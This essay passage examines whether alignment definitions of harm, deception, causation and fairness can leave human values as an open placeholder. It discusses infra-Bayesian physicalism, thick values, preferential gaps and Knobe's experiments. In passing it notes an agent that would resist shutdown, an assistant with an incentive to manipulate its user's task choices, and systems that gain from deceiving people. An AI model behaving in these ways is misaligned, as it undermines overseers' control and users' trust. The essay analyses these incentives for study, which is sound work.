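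In its original form, however, the theory could not represent every set of values. Its method for working out which computations a universe runs could show that a computation was running, but never that it wasn't, because a closer look at the physics might always reveal it. The agents in this theory judge their options by the worst case. Suppose an agent assigns a loss of 10 to any world that runs a simulation of a person in agony, and 0 to other worlds. A world that certainly runs the simulation has a worst-case loss of 10. Every other world has the same worst-case loss, because the agent can never rule the simulation out, so the agent has no reason to prevent it.

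The resulting restriction, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, is that running more computations can never make things worse. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death must be the worst possible outcome and extra copies of itself must always be good. They note that this would make such an agent harder to shut down. For an agent with wider concerns, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters, so no world full of suffering could be worse than an empty one, though most people can easily imagine worlds that are.

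This differs from leaving consent out of a description. The agent's model could include the simulated person in full detail, and one could write a loss function that counted her agony as bad, but the rest of the theory would cancel its effect. Kosoy and Appel did not intend to take a position on whether existence is better than nonexistence, but the fixed part of their theory implied one.

They suggested several ways to respond:

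- Humans may not be perfect physicalists, in which case the theory does not describe them exactly.
- Something may simply be wrong with the formalism.
- An agent can never be certain that death is the end, so what looks like a preference for death over great suffering might really be a belief in some chance of an afterlife.
- People could accept the principle and its odd consequences.

The afterlife suggestion keeps the formalism by treating a value as a belief. That seems wrong for someone who expects no afterlife and would still rather die than suffer terribly for years. Accepting the principle would mean asking people to change their values to fit the mathematics. In a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about a year later, one of its developers called the apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the formalism.

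The 2025 version drops the restriction. Roughly, it starts from the possibilities in which the fewest computations are running, so an agent no longer has to assume that any given computation might be running. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair but feared it would break another property they wanted, that describing the same world in more detail should only reduce uncertainty about which computations it runs. The order of events bears on whether a designer can choose the fixed part before knowing the values, because the mathematicians finished the structure first and had a reason to revise it after comparing it with what people care about.

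A loss function over computations still can't express some values. In this theory, it makes no difference whether a computation runs in a human brain or on a supercomputer, unless it affects which other computations run. Suppose a woman wants her son to come home from sea and would not accept an exact simulation of him in his place. If the same computations run either way, both outcomes have the same description, so any such loss function must assign them the same loss.

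## Whether a utility function can hold the content of thick values

Even if a list of outcomes records everything a person cares about, her values must still take a particular form to fill a placeholder, and in most of the definitions above that form is a utility function. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences leave out the thick content of values, and that giving each outcome a single number hides cases in which someone's values do not trade off against each other.

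### The same ranking for different reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call "preference" an extremely thin concept. Mathematically, a preference is just an ordering of two options. Whether we interpret it as a disposition to choose, a liking or a considered judgement, we learn only that one option is in some way better. A utility function that represents preferences is equally thin. People usually decide by asking whether something would be, for example, honest, funny or healthy, and a system that doesn't know these reasons is unlikely to predict what they would want in a new situation.

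Suppose Ruth and Sam have a neighbour who has just come home from hospital. Each of them can visit her, phone her or do nothing, and both rank the options in that order, with utilities of 10, 6 and 0. Ruth wants to be kind to her, whereas Sam is afraid of what the other neighbours will say. A month later the neighbour's brother dies. She wants to be left alone, but the other neighbours expect everyone to visit her. Ruth stays away and Sam visits, a difference that nobody could have predicted from their identical utilities for the three options.

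One reply is that the outcomes were described too crudely. If the descriptions also include the neighbour's comfort and the street's disapproval, each on a scale from 0 to 10, Ruth's utility can equal the comfort score and Sam's can equal 10 minus the disapproval score.

| | Comfort | Disapproval | Ruth's utility | Sam's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After hospital: visit | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
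| After hospital: phone | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| After hospital: nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| After the death: visit | 2 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| After the death: phone | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| After the death: nothing | 9 | 10 | 9 | 0 |

The two functions match for the first month and differ for the second, so a utility function over rich enough outcomes can separate kindness from fear of blame. Ruth's function doesn't include kindness as a feature. A kind person mostly thinks about the other person's good, so an AI that helped Ruth would need to know what comforts her neighbour and might manage without the concept "kind". Honesty is harder to leave out. Someone who wants to be honest with her neighbour may want this even when a lie would comfort the neighbour more, so honesty, or something close to it, has to be one of the features her utility function depends on.

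Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see merit in treating evaluative concepts as features in this way, but think it risks oversimplifying them. To judge whether an action is helpful, one has to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action furthered it. To judge whether a research paper is novel, one has to compare it with what other researchers already know. This is a good objection to simple features, but a utility function can take the result of a long calculation as its input. A definition can also rely on a thick concept without being circular, as long as it isn't defining that concept. For example, a definition of harm could use a patient's wish to be treated with dignity without saying what dignity is. But someone would still have to judge which treatment is dignified before the designer could fill the placeholder.

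Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that preferences capture what people choose but not why. They concede that a utility function could encode reasons, but only with "impractically large state spaces", meaning enormous lists of possible situations. They think it cannot easily represent, for example, that someone values honesty because it enables trust, or that she looks after her health so she can be there for her children.

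These two examples seem manageable. If a woman values health only as a means to time with her children, her utility function can put weight on the time and none on health, because her belief that health gives her more of that time is represented separately. The function also doesn't have to be enormous. Twenty yes-or-no features produce 1,048,576 possible outcomes, but if the value of each feature doesn't depend on the others, a function that adds up a weight for each feature needs only 20 numbers.

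Their objection is stronger when someone's reason for holding a value affects which arguments would change their mind. Suppose two people give family the same weight, one because she thinks it is part of any flourishing life and the other out of habit. A good argument that some people flourish without families might change only the first person's mind. To represent this difference, a utility function would have to include how each person would rank outcomes after each argument they might hear, and a list of those rankings would be impractically long.

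### Same choices, different lessons

Experimenters have produced a similar divergence in language models. In May 2026 Anthropic described two models it had fine-tuned on the same preferences about cheese. Before the fine-tuning, one model had trained on documents that attributed the preferences to valuing affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the first model then preferred accessible products in art and fashion, while the second moved towards pro-American positions on policy.

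The explanations therefore changed what the models learned from identical preferences, but written reasons do not always have this effect. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examines similar training, in which models read documents about a charter of desired behaviour. The benefit carried over inconsistently to clauses that later training left out. It shrank when the experimenters replaced the documents' demonstrations of those clauses with descriptions of models following them.

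A model that sees only a person's choices has to infer the reasons for them. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed nine language models the choices of imaginary users whose deeper values always coincided with some superficial taste. One user, for example, always chose the option that was both less harmful and more formal in style. The models then had to predict whether this user would choose a harmless but informal option or a formal one that served a different value. On average, they predicted the choice that matched the deeper value only 30 per cent of the time. The earlier choices fitted both explanations equally well, but the models usually assumed that the superficial taste mattered more, which most people would probably reject.

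### Values that do not trade off

The other objection concerns incommensurable values, which have no common scale for weighing one against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find that neither option is better and yet deny that they are equally good. Their term for this is a "preferential gap."

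A small bonus shows how a gap differs from a tie. Suppose staying would also bring her £100. If the two options had been equal, the £100 would make staying better. But she may still find that neither is better, and then no utilities fit her preferences. Because she had no preference between the original options, their utilities would have to be equal. Staying with the extra £100 would then have a higher utility than emigrating, yet she doesn't prefer it.

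A list of separate scores can represent the gap. Staying might score 9 for freedom and 2 for security, while emigrating might score 1 for freedom and 8 for security. The £100 might raise the security score for staying to 2.1, but neither option would be better on both scores. One could also give each option a range of utilities instead of a single number.

Some decision theorists think that a rational person would have no gaps in her preferences, because someone could exploit them. Suppose she can stay and have the extra £100. She agrees to swap this for emigrating, since she doesn't prefer either, and then for the same reason swaps emigrating for staying without the £100. She has lost £100 for nothing. Johan Gustafsson has developed the most extensive version of this argument. Elliott Thornley replies that she can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already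 turned down, so she would refuse the second swap. Sami Petersen has made this idea into a formal rule.

The rule protects her, but it makes her choice depend on an offer that is no longer open. Gustafsson considers this irrational. Remembering what one gave up doesn't seem obviously irrational, though. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also note that many decision theorists do not think rationality requires a complete ranking.

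#### What a gap does to the rule

If values can have gaps, a placeholder definition may need a different fixed part. In the earlier example of a sedative that reduced both pain and alertness, the patient who valued both pain relief and alertness had an exchange rate between them. Suppose a third patient cares about both but has no exchange rate.

The sedative harms her if the default is the nerve block, which would have been better in both respects. If the default is no treatment, the formula that Richens and colleagues use gives no result, because there are no utilities to subtract. The designer could count this as harm or as no harm, or give no verdict, and the patient's values give no reason to prefer any of these. Someone who wants to respect gaps therefore has to put something richer than a utility function in the slot and also rewrite F.

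Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling human decisions in three stages, which they call Evaluate, Commensurate, then Decide. The emigrant would first judge each country by separate standards such as freedom and security. She would then weigh these judgements against each other as far as she can, and might leave some options unranked, before choosing. A placeholder based on this model would require a person's evaluative concepts and how they weigh them in different situations, whereas Criterion A requires a single function.

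#### Kosoy's defence of expected utility

Kosoy keeps expected utility mainly because a great deal of successful theory builds on it, a reason that could hold even if expected utility is only an approximation. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she also answers the objection that humans have no utility functions because psychologists keep finding them to be irrational. She points out that people usually change what they do when they learn that they have behaved irrationally. This suggests that the irrational behaviour comes from limited information, limited thinking time or random error, and not from what they fundamentally want.

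Her answer works well for a shopper who buys yoghurt labelled "90 per cent fat-free" but not the same yoghurt labelled "10 per cent fat". Once he notices that the labels mean the same thing, he will probably treat them alike. Her answer works less well for the emigrant, who may know that she has no ranking and see no mistake to correct.

Kosoy accepts departures from expected utility when a concrete problem requires them, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a candidate. Suppose an AI assistant earns 10 for tidying a spreadsheet and 6 for drafting a report, and it adds up its rewards over time. It then has a reason to persuade its user to ask for spreadsheet tidying. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following a proposal by Thornley, would give the assistant complete preferences within each schedule of tasks and a preferential gap between schedules. The assistant would still try to do each task well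 but would have no reliable tendency to influence which task it gets.

This partly meets Kosoy's standard. But they accept that other designs might also remove the incentive, and say it is unclear how to engineer such gaps at scale. The example supports giving an AI incomplete preferences, but whether its user has them is a separate question.

Kosoy observes that some useful departures from expected utility, such as infra-Bayesianism and Nash bargaining, can be rewritten in expected-utility form. Infra-Bayesianism's worst-case rule, for example, becomes a game against an opponent who wants the agent to do badly. But each of these methods still gives every option a single score, so the observation does not cover someone who declines to rank two options.

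### What alignment papers mean by values

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, surveyed how alignment researchers treat values in practice. They started from four influential papers, mostly about training language models with human feedback, and collected later papers that cited them. Two annotators read each of the 94 papers that they kept. They found that:

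- 79 per cent neither define nor describe values;
- 82 per cent use preferences as a stand-in for values;
- 87 per cent use utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly;
- 66 per cent describe values in a thin way and 3 per cent in a thick way.

The last pair of figures doesn't directly support Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, because Smart and colleagues use "thick" in a different sense. They take the term from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who called a description thick if it explains what people's actions mean in their own society. Their annotators counted a paper as thin if it treated values as "entirely instrumental, evaluative and calculative", and as thick if it described them in a social context. In Williams's sense, "helpful" is a thick concept wherever it appears, yet a paper about training a model to be helpful could be counted as thin in the survey if it didn't mention any community.

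The annotators also found this question hard. They agreed only 52.8 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.239, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed much more often on whether a paper uses preferences (85.5 per cent) or utility maximisation (84.2 per cent). Smart and colleagues put average agreement at about 85 per cent, but the figures they list for individual questions average about 70 per cent.

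The choice of starting papers partly explains the high figures for preferences and utility. The usual way to train a model on human feedback is to ask people which of two answers they prefer, fit a reward function to their replies and maximise it. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the figure for utility maximisation unsurprising. The sample consists mostly of applied work on language models, so it provides little evidence about theorists such as Kosoy.

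Researchers sometimes leave values undefined deliberately. One of the surveyed papers presents its method as neutral between ethical theories as long as people give it enough feedback, which is an applied form of the placeholder strategy. But most researchers who leave values open have already decided to fill the placeholder with preferences.

### A slot with a structure

Edelman and colleagues want to fill the placeholder with something other than preferences, which they say mix values with everything else that affects a choice. If a man puts his career ahead of his relationships, his choices look the same whether he is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Economists have suggested discarding choices that people make under conditions such as addiction, or correcting for missing information. But somebody must then decide which conditions distort a choice, and preferences don't settle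 that.

They are also dissatisfied with plain text, such as the written principles that companies now use to train language models. If the principles include an instruction to be helpful, and a student asks the model for the answers to a take-home exam, the word "helpful" doesn't determine whether the model should give them.

There is some evidence that written descriptions of values leave out a lot. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of several language models on each of 49 values and measured how this changed the models' behaviour on a list of 66 values. The similarity of two values' written descriptions hardly predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a rank correlation of 0.05, where 1 is perfect). The similarity of a model's internal activity when it applied the two values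 predicted this better, at 0.45. However, the first figure comes from an automatic comparison of short descriptions, and a careful reader might have predicted more from the same text.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", a name they take from both the ethical and the anthropological uses of "thick". These models would restrict what counts as a value without saying which values to hold, much as a grammar restricts sentences or a type system restricts computer code. A type system might reject an instruction to add a number to a word, for instance, but it has no view on which number is right. They describe four kinds of restriction:

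- Values must have the right subject or format. For example, they might have to be part of living well, which would exclude "acquiring wealth" as a mere means.
- Values and norms must be connected to real situations and practices, as when a community accepts a norm or adopts it by a legitimate process.
- They must meet some basic test of fitness, such as remaining beneficial from many points of view.
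- A new value must improve on an older one, perhaps by correcting an error in it.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) put a structure of this kind into practice in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. For someone looking for a restaurant where she can reconnect with an old friend, "is it intimate enough?" expresses a value, but "is it open?" does not.

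Klingefjord and colleagues had a chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about three divisive questions, including how an AI should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The chatbot helped participants replace slogans such as "pro-choice" with criteria such as whether the answer encourages her to make her own choice. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation, and these judgements formed a "moral graph". About 89 per cent felt the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the graph was fair even if other participants did not vote their value the wisest. The results are encouraging for an interview method, but the researchers did not train a model on the graph.

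#### Whether the structure takes sides

Edelman and colleagues say that their models assume a view of what values are, though not of which moral theory is correct. The comparison with grammar makes this view sound more neutral than it is. A sentence is ungrammatical because of how its words fit together, whatever it is about. Excluding "acquiring wealth" because it is not part of living well requires a view about living well. Most of the restrictions contain evaluations, since "legitimate", "beneficial" and "improve" are also evaluative words. The moral graph handles one of these evaluations by having participants judge which value is wiser, which makes "wiser" a small placeholder inside the structure.

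A utility function would include Sam's fear of his neighbours' disapproval whatever the reason for it. A structured slot would probably leave the fear out if he only wants a quiet life, but might count it as a value if he grew up in a family that honoured its good name. This distinction seems sensible, and Sam might agree with it, but a designer who chooses the structured slot makes that decision about his life before asking him anything.

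Edelman and colleagues could answer that an unstructured slot is no more neutral than a structured one. Nobody can ask a person to compare every pair of outcomes, so a researcher has to choose which comparisons to ask about. To find out whether someone values integrity, for instance, the researcher has to ask about broken promises and awkward truths, and only someone who already understands integrity would know to ask about those. A slot that gives an addict's craving the same standing as his love for his children also reflects a value judgment, though one that is easier to overlook.

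Whether a structure is suitable depends partly on the definition it goes into. Klingefjord and colleagues explain "not merely instrumental" by saying that a value involves something the chooser wants to "uphold, honor, or cherish". That account suits an AI that gives advice about abortion. But the patient who cared only about pain wanted her hand to stop hurting, not to uphold or cherish anything. A definition of harm that accepted only values in this sense might leave out her pain.

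## Whether cause, intention and discrimination are value-free terms

Once the values have a suitable form, someone still has to write the fixed part of the definition in words. Beckers and colleagues use "caused" in their definition of harm, and definitions of deception usually contain "intend". Experiments suggest that people consult their values when they decide what someone intended or what caused an accident. If they are right to do so, these words make the fixed part evaluative too, although researchers tend to treat them as descriptive, like "square" or "gold".

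### An indifferent chairman

Philosophers disagree about whether people intentionally bring about side effects that they foresee but don't care about. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about such a case. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits. The programme will also harm the environment in one story and help it in the other. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about that effect and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the predicted side effect occurs.

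Of the people who read the first story, 82 per cent said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23 per cent of those who read the second said that he helped it intentionally, although he was equally informed and indifferent in both. Knobe then gave 42 people a story about a lieutenant who orders a squad up a hill. In one version the lieutenant knows that this will move the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, and in the other he knows that it will move them out of it. He doesn't care about this effect in either version. 77 per cent of those who read the first version said that he put the soldiers in danger intentionally, while 30 per cent of those who read the second said that he took them out of danger intentionally.

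The result has replicated well. Later experimenters found the same asymmetry among Hindi speakers and preschool children, and in 2018 so did Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 psychology studies in many countries.

If these answers reflect what "intentionally" means, then someone who knew everything the chairman believed and wanted, but did not know whether harming the environment was bad, could not predict what people would say about him. Although Knobe does not draw the comparison, this is McDowell's premise about outsiders, applied to a word that hardly anyone counts as a thick concept.

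### The professor and the pens

Norms also affect what people call a cause. In an experiment by Knobe and Ben Fraser, a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take, but professors are supposed to buy their own. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down a message. Participants tended to agree that the professor caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant did, even though she would have had a pen if either of them had not taken one.

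Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, list several related findings. People are more likely to say that an action caused an outcome if they think the action was morally wrong, and more likely to say that a person caused a bad outcome if they already think badly of that person. Violating a non-moral norm can have the same effect. Hitchcock and Knobe described a machine that short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it. When both did, people identified the red wire as the cause.

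### Part of the concept or a bias

A defender of value-free concepts can say that these answers are errors, or that people are using the words to convey something besides their meaning. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman gave the second explanation for the chairman case. As Knobe acknowledges in his reply, they did not dispute his finding about ordinary language, but suggested that people say "he did it intentionally" because it is a natural way to blame him. On that account, the concept itself would have no moral content.

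Mark Alicke's work on blame supports the view that some of these judgements are errors. In his 1992 study, people considered a driver who hit another car while speeding home. They rated him as more of a cause of the accident if he was hurrying to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for them. His reason for hurrying makes no difference to how the cars collided. It looks as though people wanted to blame him and adjusted their judgement of cause to fit. Knobe's figures are compatible with a similar effect on judgements of intention. On a scale from 0 to 6, people gave the agents in his harmful stories an average of 4.8 for blame and those in the helpful stories 1.4 for praise, and these ratings correlated with judgements of intention at 0.53. But a correlation cannot show whether blame distorts the judgement or has a proper place in it.

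The wording of the stories may matter too. Lymer and Blomberg (2019), in *Experimental Philosophy, Ethnomethodology, and Intentional Action*, point out that the story people read differs from the abstract summary on which Knobe based his interpretation. In the harm version, the vice-president says that the programme will increase profits "but" harm the environment, while in the help version it will increase profits "and" help. Only the chairman in the harm version is dismissing an objection, so the stories differ in more than the value of the side effect.

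Edouard Machery offered an explanation that doesn't rely on blame in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* (2008). He described a man who orders the largest smoothie in a shop and doesn't care that it costs a dollar more than usual. Of the people asked, 95 per cent said that he paid the extra dollar intentionally. When the smoothie instead came with a free commemorative cup that he didn't care about, 45 per cent said that he got the cup intentionally. Neither case involves wrongdoing, so Machery concluded that people treat a foreseen cost as intentional because the agent accepts it to get a benefit.

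This explains the smoothie case well, but it does not remove evaluation from the chairman's case. The readers regard harm to the environment as a cost, although the chairman doesn't, and an outsider would have to know this about the readers to predict their answers. "Cost" would then be an evaluation embedded in the concept of acting intentionally, like "good" in the analysis of courage.

The wires are the best evidence that norms are part of the concept of a cause, because nobody blames a wire. People might still consider both wires to be causes and mention only the more interesting one. But Hitchcock and Knobe argue that we pick out causes to find what to correct, and an engineer who wants to stop the short circuits should move the red wire. On that account, the preference is more than a habit of conversation, and ignoring the norm would be a mistake. The evidence about intention is more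 evenly balanced, since blame, the wording and the idea of a cost could each explain part of the asymmetry.

### Deception without a norm

A researcher who needs the word "intend" doesn't have to wait for psychologists to settle this, because she can give it a technical meaning. In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues did so in a formal definition of deception for AI systems. Roughly, one agent deceives another if:

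1. it intentionally causes the other to act as she does;
2. she acts on a false belief; and
3. it does not hold that belief itself.

Under these definitions, an agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed that thing to be true and would have acted differently had it observed the opposite. It intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action also been guaranteed to produce the outcome.

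This definition gives the same result for the chairman in both stories. Suppose the programme is worth 10 to him and dropping it is worth 0. If he would get the profit anyway, dropping the programme would also be worth 10, so he intends the profit. If the environment would suffer whatever he did, dropping the programme would still be worth 0, so he doesn't intend the harm. By the same calculation, he doesn't intend the help in the other story. The definition contains a utility function, but it is the agent's own and describes what the agent is pursuing.

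The formal definition of intention will sometimes conflict with ordinary judgement. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot gives short answers because they are cheap to produce, and it correctly predicts that some users will wrongly conclude that they can drink alcohol with their tablets. Even if these users were guaranteed to be misled anyway, long answers would be no cheaper, so by this definition the chatbot does not intend what they do and has not deceived them. If Knobe's result applies here, many people would say that the chatbot misled its users intentionally.

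Ward and colleagues have a sensible reason for using a definition that excludes the chatbot. As Soares and colleagues warned, a system that gains from deceiving people has a reason to get round any ban on it, whereas the chatbot would stop misleading people if nothing discouraged long answers. But somebody who has drunk alcohol with her tablets may care very little about that difference, and a regulator might want a definition that covers both systems. The technical term is value-free, but choosing it over a broader one requires a judgement about which failures matter. The definition also counts a bluff at poker as deception, and does not settle whether deceiving someone was wrong. It is therefore a description with the evaluation added afterwards, as in Hare's account. This works because Ward and colleagues specified the term's extension themselves, whereas Hare needed a description that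 matched the extension of a word already in use.

### A ranking of what is normal

Halpern and Hitchcock take the opposite approach to "cause" and put norms into the formalism. They begin with a problem for definitions that use only a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. Suppose lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to start the fire. With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the equation is

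fire = max(lightning, match).

On the definition that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl, both are causes, because each would have made the difference if the other had been absent. Now suppose an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison someone's coffee. A bodyguard has put an antidote in it anyway, and the victim survives. The equation is

survival = max(no poison, antidote).

The two equations have the same form, so the definition implies that the antidote caused the victim to survive. Most people would deny this, since there was no poison to counteract. No rule based only on equations of this kind and on what happened can give the right answer in both cases.

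Halpern and Hitchcock therefore add an ordering of possible worlds by how normal they are. One event still causes another only if there is a possible world in which changing the first prevents the second, but that world must now be at least as normal as the actual one. For the lightning, this is a world with neither lightning nor arson, which is more normal than the actual world. For the antidote, it is a world with poison and no antidote. Poisoning is unusual, but so is putting antidote in coffee, so this world is more normal than the actual one in one respect and less normal in another. Halpern and Hitchcock treat two such worlds as incomparable, so the world without the antidote is not at least as normal as the actual one, and the antidote is not a cause.

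The ordering also explains why people can agree about the facts but disagree about a cause. In another example, a neighbour doesn't water a homeowner's flowers during a hot, dry spell, and the flowers die.

| World | Weather | Neighbour | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Hot | Does not water | Die |
| Neighbour changed | Hot | Waters | Live |
| Weather changed | Cool | Does not water | Live |

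If neighbours don't usually water each other's flowers, the world in which the neighbour waters them is less normal than the actual one, and her failure to water them is not a cause. If she had promised to do it, that world is more normal than the actual one, and her failure is a cause. Philosophers have held at least four views about whether omissions can be causes, and Halpern and Hitchcock can represent each of them by changing how worlds are ordered by normality.

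They expect readers to object that causation would become subjective, value-laden and dependent on context. They accept this for actual causation, meaning judgements after the event about what caused a particular outcome, which people often make to assign responsibility. But they say the equations remain objective once someone has chosen suitable variables, and that people can defend and criticise an ordering on rational grounds, as a lawyer would have to do in court.

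#### A placeholder and a concession

The ordering fits the scheme C(x) = F(d(x), v), where d(x) is the equations and the events, v is the ordering, and F is the definition with its extra clause. One can state much of the ordering without the word "cause", for instance by saying that the neighbour ought to have kept her promise. In *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), Halpern and Hitchcock discuss an alternative by Franz Huber in which rankings of normality also contain the information in the equations, but they prefer to treat causal structure and normality as distinct.

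The ordering is therefore another placeholder. McDowell's point about extension also holds here, because an outsider who had only the equations could not say what killed the flowers. The concept can still be separated into descriptive and evaluative parts, as the simple definition of harm could. Halpern and Hitchcock do not discuss McDowell.

But this placeholder is harder to fill than a utility function. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) notes that the ordering is meant to cover both statistical and normative judgements. Suppose most drivers on a road do 80 where the limit is 70, and one of them crashes at 80. His speed was normal statistically but not legally. A traffic survey could supply the statistical ordering, but choosing between the two orderings is a judgement about what the word "cause" is for in this case.

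In the flower example, different orderings can make the neighbour a cause, the weather a cause, both or neither, so no pattern of verdicts about these two could count against the theory. The theory still rules out some causes, because the ordering can only remove causes from those that the equations allow. If a passer-by's sneeze makes no difference in the equations, no ordering could make it the cause of the flowers' death. But anyone who chooses the ordering by first asking what caused the death is using the concept of causation to fill a placeholder in its own definition.

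A definition of harm that used this notion of cause would have a third gap to fill, besides the utility function and the default.

### Fairness with similarity left open

Definitions of fairness in machine learning raise the same questions about a word that is plainly evaluative. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed that a fair system treats similar people similarly. If M(x) is the set of probabilities with which the system gives person x each possible result, their condition is

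D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), for every two people x and y.

D measures how differently the system treats two people, and here d measures how different they are for the purpose at hand. Suppose a bank's system gives one applicant a loan with a probability of 0.7 and another with a probability of 0.5, so D is 0.2. The treatment is fair if d is 0.3 but unfair if d is 0.1.

Dwork and colleagues leave the distance metric d open and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it. This makes d an evaluative placeholder, though it is a distance rather than a utility function. Suppose the second applicant has a lower income because she spent three years caring for her father. The bank may treat her worse if the metric counts her lower income as a difference, but not if the metric ignores it. Whoever chooses the metric therefore has to decide most of what people dispute about fair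 lending.

#### Which paths are fair

Other definitions rely on causes. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) describes a standard example in detail, graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

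Two imaginary departments can reproduce the totals. One accepts 60 per cent of its applicants and the other 20 per cent, whatever their sex. If 60 per cent of men and 37.5 per cent of women apply to the first, and the rest apply to the second, the university accepts 44 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women. A causal diagram of this case has an arrow from sex to choice of department and another from department to admission. It may also have a direct arrow from sex to admission, to represent officials' preference for men, but here that arrow would have no effect.

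Whether the nine-point gap is unfair then depends on whether the path through choice of department is fair. A designer who uses path-specific effects keeps only the effects of race or sex that travel along paths deemed fair (Phenomenal World, 2019). If applicants' choices are their own business, the path is fair and the measured discrimination is zero. If schools steer girls away from the subjects with more places, someone might mark the path unfair, and the measure rises to nine points. The placeholder is the marking of paths as fair or unfair, since the diagram itself is supposed to be fixed.

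### Discrimination as a thick concept

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist at Yale, has used the idea of a thick concept to argue directly against definitions of this kind. She first made the argument about policing in *Detecting Discrimination In Policing (Or, The Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking…)* (2015) and developed it in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019). She argues against the view that discrimination is the effect of race alone. On that view, an investigator imagines two people identical except for race and asks whether the police, or an employer, would treat them differently.

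She argues that "discrimination" is a thick concept in Williams's sense. The word does not mean "choosing + bad" or "arresting + mean", because anti-discrimination law does not forbid every bad choice or every mean arrest. She defines an action as discriminatory if it acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. Applying this definition requires an account of what the categories are in a particular society and a moral theory of what is fair given those categories. She calls these "black boxes" and does not try to fill them.

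The argument works against a definition that mentions only cause and effect. But her alternative looks much like Elstein and Hurka's analysis of "just". On her account, what matters is how an action bears on a social category, and a moral theory determines when that is objectionable. Path-specific fairness also leaves room for a moral theory, which determines how the paths are marked. So her point that discrimination is thick does not by itself refute a definition that leaves the evaluation open. She would also need to show that the diagram cannot be drawn before the evaluation.

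#### What the diagram assumes about sex

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument about causal diagrams comes closer to this. These diagrams assume modularity, which means that each arrow represents a mechanism that could, at least in principle, be changed without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion to illustrate the problem with this assumption. If a diagram has an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass", modularity implies that every Catholic could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue without changing what "Catholic" means. One person can stop going to Mass and still be Catholic, but the practice is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. It constitutes the category, much as two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom constitute a water molecule, rather than being an effect of it.

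They say the same about sex. In the Berkeley diagram, sex is a trait that a person has and that then influences her choice of department. On their view, the fact that people regard mathematics as a male subject is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. A statistician who holds department choice fixed to isolate the effect of "sex itself" has therefore removed part of what she wanted to study.

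Their best example is an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and perhaps wrong, but it isn't discrimination in the sense that concerns the law. It would be if people with attached earlobes were generally steered into some careers and out of others. So the direct effect of a trait is discriminatory only because of the wider pattern, which the method leaves out.

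The example shows that the wrong depends on the pattern, but not quite that the pattern is part of what sex is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann acknowledge that a full defence of their view of social categories would need a separate treatment. One could instead hold that sex is a bodily trait and that acting on it is discriminatory in societies where much else depends on it. Even then, a definition of discrimination would need information about the whole society, which a diagram of one university's admissions leaves out.

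Their complaint also may not be about evaluation. They think researchers should first diagram what constitutes a category and then argue about which treatment of it is wrong, which keeps description and evaluation separate. If they are right, the usual diagrams describe categories incorrectly, but a better description might still be value-free.

### Race at two levels

Several researchers have tried to defend causal definitions. James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed studying the effect of perceived race, which an experimenter can vary by changing the name on a job application. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) have since examined the appeal to perception at length in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*. Naftali Weinberger treats names as signals of race rather than part of it. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*,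 find both replies inadequate. If race is partly a matter of names, schools and neighbourhoods, then perceiving someone's race is closely tied to how one perceives those features. If all such features are only signals, then race consists of little except appearance and ancestry, which is the view that the critics reject.

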